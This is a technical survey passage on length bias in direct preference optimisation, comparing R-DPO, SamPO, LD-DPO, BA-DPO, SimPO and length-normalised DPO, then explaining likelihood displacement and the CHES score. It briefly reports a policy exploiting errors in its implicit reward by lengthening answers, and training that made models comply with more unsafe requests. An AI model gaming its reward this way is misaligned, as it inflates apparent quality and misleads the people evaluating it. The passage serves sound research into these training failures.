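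Park and colleagues measured how DPO's implicit reward varies with answer length. On answers from the dataset, the reward had little or no correlation with length. On the trained policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward. They conclude that the policy exploits errors in its implicit reward outside the training data, much as a policy in RLHF exploits a reward model.

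Some of this correlation is probably automatic. When a policy writes its own tokens, the average log-ratio at each step is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. At a divergence of 0.03 per token, 100 extra tokens add about 3 to the summed log-ratio. Any policy that has moved away from its reference will therefore tend to assign higher implicit rewards to its own longer answers, even if it has no bias toward length. The doubled output is better evidence of a problem than the correlation, but the raters' preference could also explain it.

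### R-DPO's length penalty

To control length, Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

maximise E[ r(x, τ) − αT ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The DPO derivation goes through with r − αT in place of r. Solving for the raters' reward gives

r(x, τ) = β · log( π\*(τ | x) / π_ref(τ | x) ) + β · log Z(x) + αT

and putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss of their method, R-DPO:

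L_R-DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( βh + α(T⁺ − T⁻) ) ]

The plus sign is correct, even though it seems to reward long preferred responses, because r is the reward behind the labels, and the labels include the raters' preferences about length. When the preferred response is longer, the extra term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy needs a smaller margin than it does when the preferred response is shorter and the term is negative. In the template from the first section, R-DPO is DPO with a target margin of m = α(T⁻ − T⁺).

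In the example pair, the preferred trajectory is three steps longer. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the length term adds 0.15 to the scaled margin of 0.09, and the gradient weight falls from 0.478 to 0.440. If 75% of raters prefer τ⁺, the optimal raw margin falls from 11 to 9.5. If the shorter, three-step trajectory had been preferred with the same raw margin, the length term would have raised the weight from 0.478 to 0.515.

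Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the dataset. At a fixed β, the penalty brought answer lengths much closer to those of the model before preference training. It raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The gains were larger between runs with answers of equal length. Penalised runs with a small β gave answers as long as those from the β = 0.5 runs, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR.

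Those penalised runs also had a higher KL divergence from the reference policy. Across all the runs, length and KL divergence were only weakly correlated, so long answers don't reliably indicate that the policy has moved far from the reference.

On HH, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers and reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, while the penalised run kept improving over two epochs. The penalised run finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO's early peak reflects GPT-4's bias towards long answers, which would also put the penalised model at a disadvantage in the comparison. The penalty had little effect on Phi-2, a different small model. Average length fell from 276 to 269 tokens, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, rose from 6.48 to 6.50.

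### SamPO's down-sampling

R-DPO corrects for the raters' preference, while SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, changes the sum. It counts the tokens in the shorter response, draws that many at random from the longer one, and sums only those log-ratios:

h = Σ_{t ∈ S⁺} log( π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) / π_ref(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) ) − Σ_{t ∈ S⁻} log( π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) / π_ref(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) )

Here S⁺ and S⁻ are the sets of sampled positions, each of size min(T⁺, T⁻). For the example pair, SamPO keeps all three dispreferred steps and three of the six preferred ones, so the raw margin is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 instead of 0.9. Averaged over the random draws, the margin equals the difference between the two mean log-ratios multiplied by the shorter length, so pairs of long responses still have larger margins than pairs of short ones.

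The best evidence that the sum matters comes from Lu and colleagues, who split UltraFeedback by length. The preferred response was always the longer one in one subset of 27,000 pairs and always the shorter one in another. They trained Tulu 2 13B, which had averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks before this training.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
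| Preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO collapsed on the second subset, and its instruction-following score fell from 37% before training to 6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to underestimated rewards. A more direct explanation is the one suggested earlier for SDPO's collapses: lowering every term by the same amount raises the margin whenever the dispreferred side is longer. SamPO has the same number of terms on both sides, so a shared shift cancels and there is no such incentive.

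SamPO's effect on output length is less consistent. On HH, Lu and colleagues report that its outputs averaged 113 tokens, against 250 for DPO, and had a higher win rate over the starting model (83% against 74%). On TL;DR, its summaries were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54) and also won more often. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, human annotators accepted 78% of answers after SamPO, 72% after DPO and 70% before either was applied.

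Liu, Bai and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback with six starting models. Their own method, LD-DPO, leaves the log-probabilities of tokens up to the length of the shorter response unchanged and multiplies the rest by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, the example's raw margin would be 0.75. The table shows average response lengths in tokens on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
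|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B Base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 399 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the answers of every model, by 8% to 41%. R-DPO brought them back to roughly the starting length, and SamPO removed only part of the increase. LD-DPO had the best length-corrected win rate in all six cases, for example 44.0% against DPO's 40.2% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. However, Liu, Bai and colleagues chose LD-DPO's factor for each model by the results, while they used a single α for R-DPO. LD-DPO did worse with a factor of 0 than with 0.5 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which suggests that the extra tokens contain information about quality.

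### BA-DPO and the MultiPref comparison

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate the raters' bias during training instead of fixing a penalty in advance. They used MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgements by 227 identified annotators. They call a response long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. Such pairs make up 59% of the judgements, and the longer response wins 73% of them. The simplest version of their loss is

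L_BA-DPO(θ, b) = −E[ log σ( βh + b(δ⁺ − δ⁻) ) ]

where δ is 1 for a long response and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts b together with the policy. Another version gives each annotator a separate deviation from a shared mean, and it produces nearly the same policy. In the smaller of their two models, b settled at about 0.8. At that value, the example pair's scaled margin rises from 0.09 to 0.89 and its gradient weight falls from 0.478 to 0.29, because bias already explains much of the longer trajectory's win.

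Ferrara and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured length and how accurately the implicit reward predicts held-out judgements. The gap in the table is the reward's accuracy on pairs that differ in length minus its accuracy on the other pairs, in percentage points. A large positive gap means the policy has learned to predict judgements from length.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
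|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |

R-DPO removed most of the added length, leaving answers slightly longer than the reference policy's. Its gap is negative, however, which Ferrara and colleagues read as a preference for the shorter response when ranking responses. They had already lowered α from the published value of 0.02 to 0.005. At 0.02, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and 70% of them contained Markdown formatting, against 62% with DPO. A penalty per token is hard to transfer between datasets because length differences vary so much. At α = 0.02, a length difference of 150 tokens shifts the scaled margin by 3, while the average difference in HH would shift it by less than 0.1.

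SamPO produced longer answers than DPO on the small model and made no clear difference to length on the larger one. This makes sense if the main cause here is the annotators' preference for longer answers, because down-sampling leaves that preference in the labels. SamPO also shrinks the margins of pairs with unequal lengths, so the loss flattens later, as it would with a smaller β. Its higher KL divergence from the reference policy on the small model (0.044 per token, against 0.033 for DPO) is consistent with this.

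BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the gap, but we can't tell from the votes whether half is the right amount. Adding a constant to the reward of every long response and subtracting it from b leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so annotators who are biased towards length produce the same data as annotators who rightly find longer answers better. Ferrara and colleagues prove this and call the choice between the two readings normative.

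In practice, the optimiser's settings determine whether the bias parameter or the policy absorbs the length effect. The bias parameter starts at zero and has a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the small model's policy, so it can absorb the effect first. A version with a separate parameter for each annotator and no shared mean learned more slowly and removed only 17% of the added length. The automatic judge cannot settle the question either, because its scores on the 8B model rose with answer length.

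In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues augment the data with information that ordinary votes lack, so that training distinguishes a requirement about length from a preference about content. Their Rc-DPO method applies this to direct training. They report less length bias and better adherence to explicit length instructions, which fine-tuned models otherwise follow poorly.

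## Averaging the log-likelihood over length

R-DPO and SamPO keep DPO's sum and adjust it. A simpler correction is to divide each trajectory's score by its number of steps, so that the loss compares averages. *AlphaPO* (2025) credits the reference-free loss ORPO with introducing averaging, but RRHF, a ranking loss from 2023, had already compared average log-likelihoods. SimPO, which averages the log-likelihood, and length-normalised DPO, which averages the log-ratio, later made averaging common.

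### The two averaged losses

With T⁺ and T⁻ for the two lengths, Meng and colleagues define SimPO as

L_SimPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( βh − m ) ]

h = (1/T⁺) · log π(τ⁺) − (1/T⁻) · log π(τ⁻)

Meng and colleagues chose the average log-likelihood because it is close to the quantity that guides text generation. Beam search, for example, often uses it to rank candidate texts. This reason is weaker for chat models, which usually sample one token at a time without comparing whole responses. Meng and colleagues themselves used sampling to produce their AlpacaEval answers.

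Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, kept the reference policy and averaged the log-ratio instead:

L_LN-DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ(βh) ]

h = (1/T⁺) · log( π(τ⁺)/π_ref(τ⁺) ) − (1/T⁻) · log( π(τ⁻)/π_ref(τ⁻) )

For the example pair, the two losses are:

| | Preferred average | Dispreferred average | Raw margin h | β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
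| SimPO with m = 0 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.513 |
| Length-normalised DPO | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.313 |

The preferred trajectory has a lower summed log-likelihood than the dispreferred one (−5.4 versus −3.3) but a higher average per step. Averaging therefore stops its three extra steps from lowering its score relative to the dispreferred trajectory.

The raw margins match because the reference policy gives both trajectories the same average, −1.0. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that, in general, length-normalised DPO is SimPO with a different target margin for each pair, equal to β times the gap between the reference policy's two averages.

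SimPO's own target margin is the same for every pair. For one of their models, Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and m = 1.6, so the preferred response's average log-likelihood must exceed the dispreferred one's by 0.8 to meet the margin. The typical preferred token is then about 2.2 times as probable as the typical dispreferred one. These settings raise the example pair's loss to 1.46 and its gradient weight from 0.40 to 0.77.

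### Converting β

If both responses have L tokens, dividing by L has the same effect as dividing β by L. An averaged loss with coefficient β therefore acts like a summed loss with coefficient β/L:

| Tokens per response | Averaged β = 0.1 | Averaged β = 2 | Averaged β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| 5,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

Because of this averaging, β is set near 5 instead of DPO's usual 0.1, but the two values are equivalent only for responses of 50 tokens. At 300 tokens, a common length for chat, β = 5 corresponds to 0.017 in a summed loss, near the lower end of the range that people search for DPO. For long reasoning traces, it corresponds to a far smaller value than people normally choose for a summed loss.

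The conversion also explains a failure in Lu and colleagues' experiments. They trained all their baselines with β = 0.1 for three epochs, and SimPO collapsed until they returned to β = 2.5 and one epoch. When the log-likelihood is averaged over length, a β of 0.1 makes the loss almost a straight line, so it never flattens and every pair keeps contributing to the gradient.

When the lengths differ, no single conversion of β works for both trajectories. In the example, β = 5 acts like 0.83 for the preferred trajectory and 1.67 for the dispreferred one.

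### How much each token counts

The gradient of either loss for one pair is

∇L = −β · σ(m − βh) · [ (1/T⁺) ∇ log π(τ⁺) − (1/T⁻) ∇ log π(τ⁻) ]

with m = 0 for length-normalised DPO. Each token's log-probability therefore has a coefficient that shrinks as its response gets longer. At the start of training, when h is zero, the coefficients compare as follows:

| | Per token, 50 tokens | Per token, 500 tokens | Whole response, 50 tokens | Whole response, 500 tokens |
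|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

DPO weights every token equally, so long responses dominate the update. Averaging the log-likelihood over length gives each response equal weight instead, so a token in one response has ten times the influence of a token in a response ten times as long.

Averaging cancels any shift that all tokens share, as SamPO's down-sampling does. This removes the probable cause of DPO's collapse on data where the preferred response was always shorter.

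But with averaging, shared opening steps no longer cancel as they do in DPO's sum. If the two example trajectories begin with the same action, that action has weight 1/6 in the preferred trajectory and 1/3 in the dispreferred one, so training makes it less likely only because the dispreferred trajectory is shorter. On the same pair, DMPO with γ near 1 wrongly makes the action more likely.

### SimPO's original experiments

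Meng and colleagues tested SimPO in 2024 on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a Base and an Instruct version. The Base models trained on UltraFeedback. Each Instruct model wrote five responses per prompt, and a small reward model picked the best and worst as the pair. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
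| Mistral 7B Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 44.7 |

SimPO scored 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO. Tuning may account for some of this, since the search ranges allowed 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. But R-DPO also had 48, and SimPO beat it by at least 3.6 points. Averaging alone was not enough to beat DPO. RRHF and ORPO also use average log-likelihoods, together with an imitation term, and both scored below DPO in all four setups.

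To see which part of SimPO mattered, Meng and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| Loss | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| No target margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| No length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without normalisation, the models produced long, repetitive text and scored below DPO. Their answers were 22% to 26% longer in three of four comparisons and 6% shorter in the fourth. The size of the drop in score depends on β. If β stayed near 2 without the division by length, it was equivalent to a β of several hundred with averaging, so most pairs would have had a gradient weight close to 0 or 1 from the start.

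The target margin mattered much more for the Base model. As the margin increased, the average log-likelihood became steadily better at predicting held-out labels, but the win rate rose and then fell.

In later updates to the paper, which used a better reward model to choose the pairs, SimPO achieved a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 53.7% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and DPO achieved 48.2%. Their uncorrected win rates were both 47.5%, so SimPO's lead came entirely from the correction for length. SimPO training also reduced the model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 78.5% to 57.4%, and on general knowledge from 61.7% to 54.9%. A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶ prevented nearly all of this loss but cut the AlpacaEval score to 38.8%. This trade-off did not appear on Gemma 2 9B, where SimPO reached 72.4% and DPO 67.8%, and both kept the starting model's maths and knowledge scores.

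### Adding length normalisation to DPO

SimPO differs from DPO in three ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Meng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by adding length normalisation to DPO and changing nothing else in the loss. On Mistral 7B Base, the AlpacaEval score rose from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's. On Mistral 7B Instruct, it fell from 26.8% to 21.7%.

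They attribute the difference to the data. In the Base setting, the preferred responses were much longer than the dispreferred ones, while in the Instruct setting the two had similar lengths. If they are right, averaging helps when there is a length bias to correct and hurts when there isn't. Two models are weak evidence for this rule, but a later result fits it.

Ahrabian and colleagues compared the losses across a wide grid of settings. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one safety dataset, tested it on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. At their best settings, the three methods were close:

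| | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, relative to DPO | – | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Mean length, relative to DPO's 119.8 tokens | – | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence, relative to DPO | – | −26.0% | −20.7% |

In direct comparisons, SimPO's best model beat each of the others only 51% of the time. The difference was larger away from the best settings. DPO's best model won 47.5% of comparisons with SimPO's best, but its 75th-percentile model won only 44.3% against SimPO's 75th-percentile model. Many DPO runs barely improved on the starting model. The averaged losses were therefore easier to tune, which matters to anyone who can do only a few runs. A 0.3% gain in mean score is too small to show by itself that length-normalised DPO is superior, which is what Wu and Echarghaoui cite this paper as showing.

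### Annotators that reward length

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, offers a theoretical reason to average. Many datasets use a language model or a reward model as the annotator, and these tend to favour longer responses. Malladi assumes that the annotator's reward grows in proportion to length,

r_LM(x, τ) = T · r\*(x, τ)

where r\* is the quality per token that training should actually pursue. Dividing by T recovers r\*. Setting r\* equal to the policy's average log-likelihood and putting the difference between two responses into the logistic function gives SimPO's loss without β or the target margin. The argument also links averaging to an older branch of reinforcement learning that maximises the average reward per step, which is useful when a task may never end.

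Malladi calls this derivation "hand-wavy" and says it is not a general guideline for designing objectives. Malladi started from length normalisation and worked backwards to a justification, so other losses might suit the same situation equally well or better. The derivation assumes without evidence that r\* follows the Bradley-Terry model, and it cannot connect the annotator's reward to what people want. Malladi also urges more caution about correcting human preferences in this way, since a longer answer may really be more helpful.

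Averaging also leaves the bias in the labels, as does SamPO. It divides the policy's score by length, but not the annotator's reward. If two responses of 300 and 200 tokens both have a quality of 0.01 per token, their rewards are 3 and 2, so the annotator picks the longer one 73% of the time. The averaged loss is then lowest when the longer response has the higher average log-likelihood, although r\* is equal for both.

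### Length-normalised DPO in open models

Length-normalised DPO spread largely through *Tulu 3* (2024), a fully documented set of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers compared several methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model and using a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all these runs. They averaged each method's scores over a range of benchmarks.

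| Method | β | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO has the best score, and the final models used it with β = 5 for one epoch. But the table has no one-epoch run of plain DPO, and over three epochs plain DPO did better than length-normalised DPO with β = 5. Stopping early may therefore explain the best score as much as averaging does. The three-epoch runs also improve steadily as β rises from 2 to 15, as expected if a small β lets margins grow too far in a long run.

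Other projects then adopted the recipe, mostly without testing it again. *Olmo 3* (2025) used β = 5 for two reasoning models and one chat model, varying only the learning rate and the amount of data. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public preference datasets by training eight models, seven of them with β = 5. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the same averaged loss and β for OLMo 2 but a plain sum in its standard DPO experiments. These choices show how common averaging has become, but they are not independent evidence that it works better than summing.

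*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares the two averaged losses on the same pairs. Length-normalised DPO raised a Tülu 3 model's average score from 57.2 to 63.4, and SimPO raised it to 62.4. Most of the gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where length-normalised DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO scored 28.4, even though SimPO became known for its results on that benchmark. The average difference on the other ten benchmarks is about 0.3 points.

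SimPO has not consistently outperformed plain DPO either. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scored chat answers on a ten-point scale. SimPO was slightly ahead of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B (6.62 against 6.45) but slightly behind on SmolLM 3B (4.59 against 4.70) and on a third model family (7.33 against 7.39).

*Limite 1B* applies length-normalised DPO to long mathematical reasoning. After distilling a larger model, its developers ran 140 updates with β = 5, on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred solution and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the dispreferred one. They averaged the log-likelihood over length so that training would favour neither short nor long responses. With 128,000 tokens of context, accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points on all seven benchmarks, but with a limit of 64,000 tokens it fell on four of them.

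This pattern suggests that the solutions got longer and more of them reached the lower of the two limits. Before this stage, doubling the limit added 0.1 points on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, while afterwards it added 7.7. The comparison isn't exact because the two sets of evaluations also differed in how many requests ran at once. There was also no run with summed DPO. Still, averaging evidently doesn't guarantee constant length.

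### A case where averaging hurt

The clearest evidence against averaging comes from *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its method, AttentionPO, prompts the starting model to judge which of two responses is better and measures the attention on each token, meaning how strongly that token contributes to the judgment. Tokens with more attention get more weight in the loss. The weights within a response add up to its length, as they do in DPO.

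Huang and colleagues then made the weights add up to 1, which turns the weighted sum into a weighted average. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the results were:

| Benchmark | Weighted sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.1% | 44.6% |

A badly scaled β does not explain the result. β was raised from 0.005 to 2.0, and responses averaged about 360 tokens, so the new value was equivalent to a β of about 0.0056 on the summed log-likelihood, close to the original 0.005.

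Huang and colleagues suggest that the averaged loss no longer matches the reinforcement learning objective, because it maximizes the average reward per token at the expense of the total. Another explanation is that averaging had little length bias to correct, as in the Mistral 7B Instruct test, where it also hurt performance. The starting model wrote both responses in each pair, and their lengths were nearly equal, with means of 357 tokens for the preferred and 366 for the dispreferred. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, the preferred responses average 269 tokens and the dispreferred 235.

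Only the length-corrected score rose, as would happen if the averaged model wrote shorter answers and the judge preferred longer ones. The unequal weights may also interact with averaging in ways that don't apply to ordinary DPO. In the same paper's runs on this model, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval (56.8% against 49.0%) and narrowly on Arena-Hard, but lost on MT-Bench.

### What averaging discards

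Averaging discards the number of steps. Suppose each bad step has a log-ratio of −1 and every other step has zero. A 10-step trajectory with one bad step and a 100-step trajectory with ten both average −0.1, although their sums are −1 and −10. Each bad step also counts ten times as much in the shorter trajectory. This may be reasonable for prose, where one clumsy sentence matters less in a long essay, but it makes little sense for an agent that deletes the wrong file, since ninety-nine good steps don't make the deletion less harmful.

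In a trajectory of fixed length, neither the sum nor the average of the log-likelihoods distinguishes one very bad step from many slightly bad ones. A drop of 10 in one token's log-probability lowers the average of a 100-token response by 0.1, as does a drop of 0.1 in every token. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) report single-token drops of about this size after DPO training on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in a response was typically around −10. The average can therefore barely change even when the probability of one token has fallen almost to zero.

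For multi-step tasks, averaging also invalidates the telescoping argument for DPO's sum. Dividing a trajectory's total reward by its length also divides the starting value V\*(s₀), which then no longer cancels between trajectories of different lengths. In the example, one trajectory has V\*(s₀)/6 and the other has V\*(s₀)/3. If the labels reflect total reward, as they do when a program scores the outcome of a task, the averaged loss fits the wrong quantity.

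The same mismatch changes the optimal policy. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r, and the data and the policy are rich enough, the minimum of length-normalised DPO is

π(τ | x) = π_ref(τ | x) · exp( T · (r(x, τ) − c(x)) / β )

where c(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. RLHF's optimum has no factor T. With β = 5, a response whose reward is 0.1 above c(x) becomes 7.4 times as likely if it has 100 tokens and about 400 times as likely if it has 300. A response below c(x) loses more probability the longer it is. At its optimum, then, the averaged loss is not neutral about length: it amplifies whatever the labels reward or punish, and does so more strongly in long responses. Short training runs stop well before this point, which may be why averaging usually shortens answers in practice.

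## Why the preferred trajectory can become less likely

The direct losses score a pair by the difference between the two trajectories' log-likelihoods, whether these are summed or averaged and with or without a reference policy. The loss can therefore fall while the preferred trajectory becomes less likely, as long as the dispreferred one's log-likelihood falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In one of their experiments, it made models comply with more unsafe requests even though they were being trained to refuse them.

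### A difference without a level

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data compare only the first two, with the first preferred. The reference policy gives these two a probability of 0.1 each and the third 0.8. Training moves the probabilities to 0.05, 0.001 and 0.949. The preferred response is now half as likely as before, but the raw margin has risen from 0 to log 50, or about 3.9, and with β = 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.517.

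Many other policies have exactly the same margin and loss:

| Policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Preferred response falls | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.949 |
| Third response stays the same | 0.196 | 0.004 | 0.800 |
| Preferred response rises sharply | 0.465 | 0.009 | 0.526 |

CPL's null space describes this freedom, and the example pair has it too. Subtracting 1 from both of the policy's log-likelihoods gives −6.4 for the preferred trajectory and −4.3 for the dispreferred one. The raw margin is still 0.9, but the preferred trajectory is now less likely than under the reference policy, where its log-likelihood is −6.0.

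The preferred trajectory's likelihood does not stop falling by itself, because the optimal margin is infinite for pairs with a single label. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three.

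### The softmax and the squeezing effect

The loss permits all of these policies, and which one training reaches depends partly on the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. The table gives the change in each log-probability, per unit of step size, for a small gradient step on the logits themselves, starting from probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

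| Step | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the dispreferred response only | −0.46 | −1.46 | +0.24 |
| Raise the preferred response only | +1.46 | +0.46 | −0.24 |
| Both, as in DPO | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

In the top row, the freed probability goes to the response that was already the most likely, and even the preferred response becomes less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, which studies how an update on one example changes a model's predictions on others. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy data (responses the policy did not generate) makes even the desired outputs less likely.

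The effect is stronger when the dispreferred response is already improbable. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.05, the dispreferred one 0.001 and the third 0.949, the same downward push lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 0.85 instead of 0.46. If the dispreferred response has a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the push raises the preferred response's log-probability by 0.24. A policy's own samples are rarely as improbable as text from elsewhere, which may be one reason DPO benefits from training on them.

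The bottom row doesn't fit this account, because the preferred response becomes more likely when both pushes are applied together. Razin and colleagues prove that this always happens when responses are single tokens and only the last layer's weights can change. The preferred response's log-probability then changes in proportion to 1 − π(τ⁺) + π(τ⁻), which is never negative.

I don't think the proof rules out squeezing for longer responses. Once two responses diverge, the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the dispreferred one act on predictions in different contexts, so they need not cancel. But the downward push can affect predictions in the preferred response's contexts only through shared parameters.

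### Shared parameters and similar responses

Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods with respect to the network's parameters. A small DPO step on one pair changes log π(τ⁺) in proportion to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

The first term comes from directly raising the likelihood of the preferred response, and the second is a side effect of lowering the likelihood of τ⁻. The preferred response becomes less likely whenever the second term exceeds the first, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and g⁻ to be longer than g⁺.

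A less likely response tends to have a larger gradient. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a norm between 1 and 1.4 if the token is very improbable, but only 0.10 to 0.14 if its probability is 0.9. DPO weights the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred log-likelihoods equally, so the update from an improbable dispreferred token can be ten times as large as the update from a probable preferred one.

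Under a softmax, the gradient of a token's probability shrinks along with the probability, so training pushes a one-in-ten-million token hardly more than a 1% token. Im and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that a token's gradient is inversely proportional to its likelihood, so that the rarest tokens dominate.

Razin and colleagues' analysis explains the role of similarity. A language model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token, the unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's logit. As an invented example, suppose unembeddings had a single dimension, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the difference between their unembeddings, −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. If the hidden embedding moves by 0.5, the logit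 of "No" falls by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75, so the margin between them grows as intended, but the logit of "Yes" rises by 0.5.

Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the difference between the unembeddings of two similar tokens can still point in a very different direction from either. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma 2B, the difference has a component of 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and 3.14 perpendicular to it.

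Razin and colleagues tested for the effect by running DPO for 100 steps on one prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were other spellings, such as "yes". These results rule out several earlier explanations, including limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples and long responses. The effect also occurred without prior supervised fine-tuning.

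Each figure is the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, and can follow an earlier rise. For both of the Gemma 2B pairs in the main comparison, the preferred token finished well above its starting probability. In the OLMo runs, the shift to the opposite meaning was temporary. "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space. Ordinary training usually uses each pair only once or a few times, so it may stop before such a recovery.

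### The CHES score

For responses of several tokens, Razin and colleagues condense their analysis into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred one:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score has the same form as the gradient condition but with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred trajectory's likelihood. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

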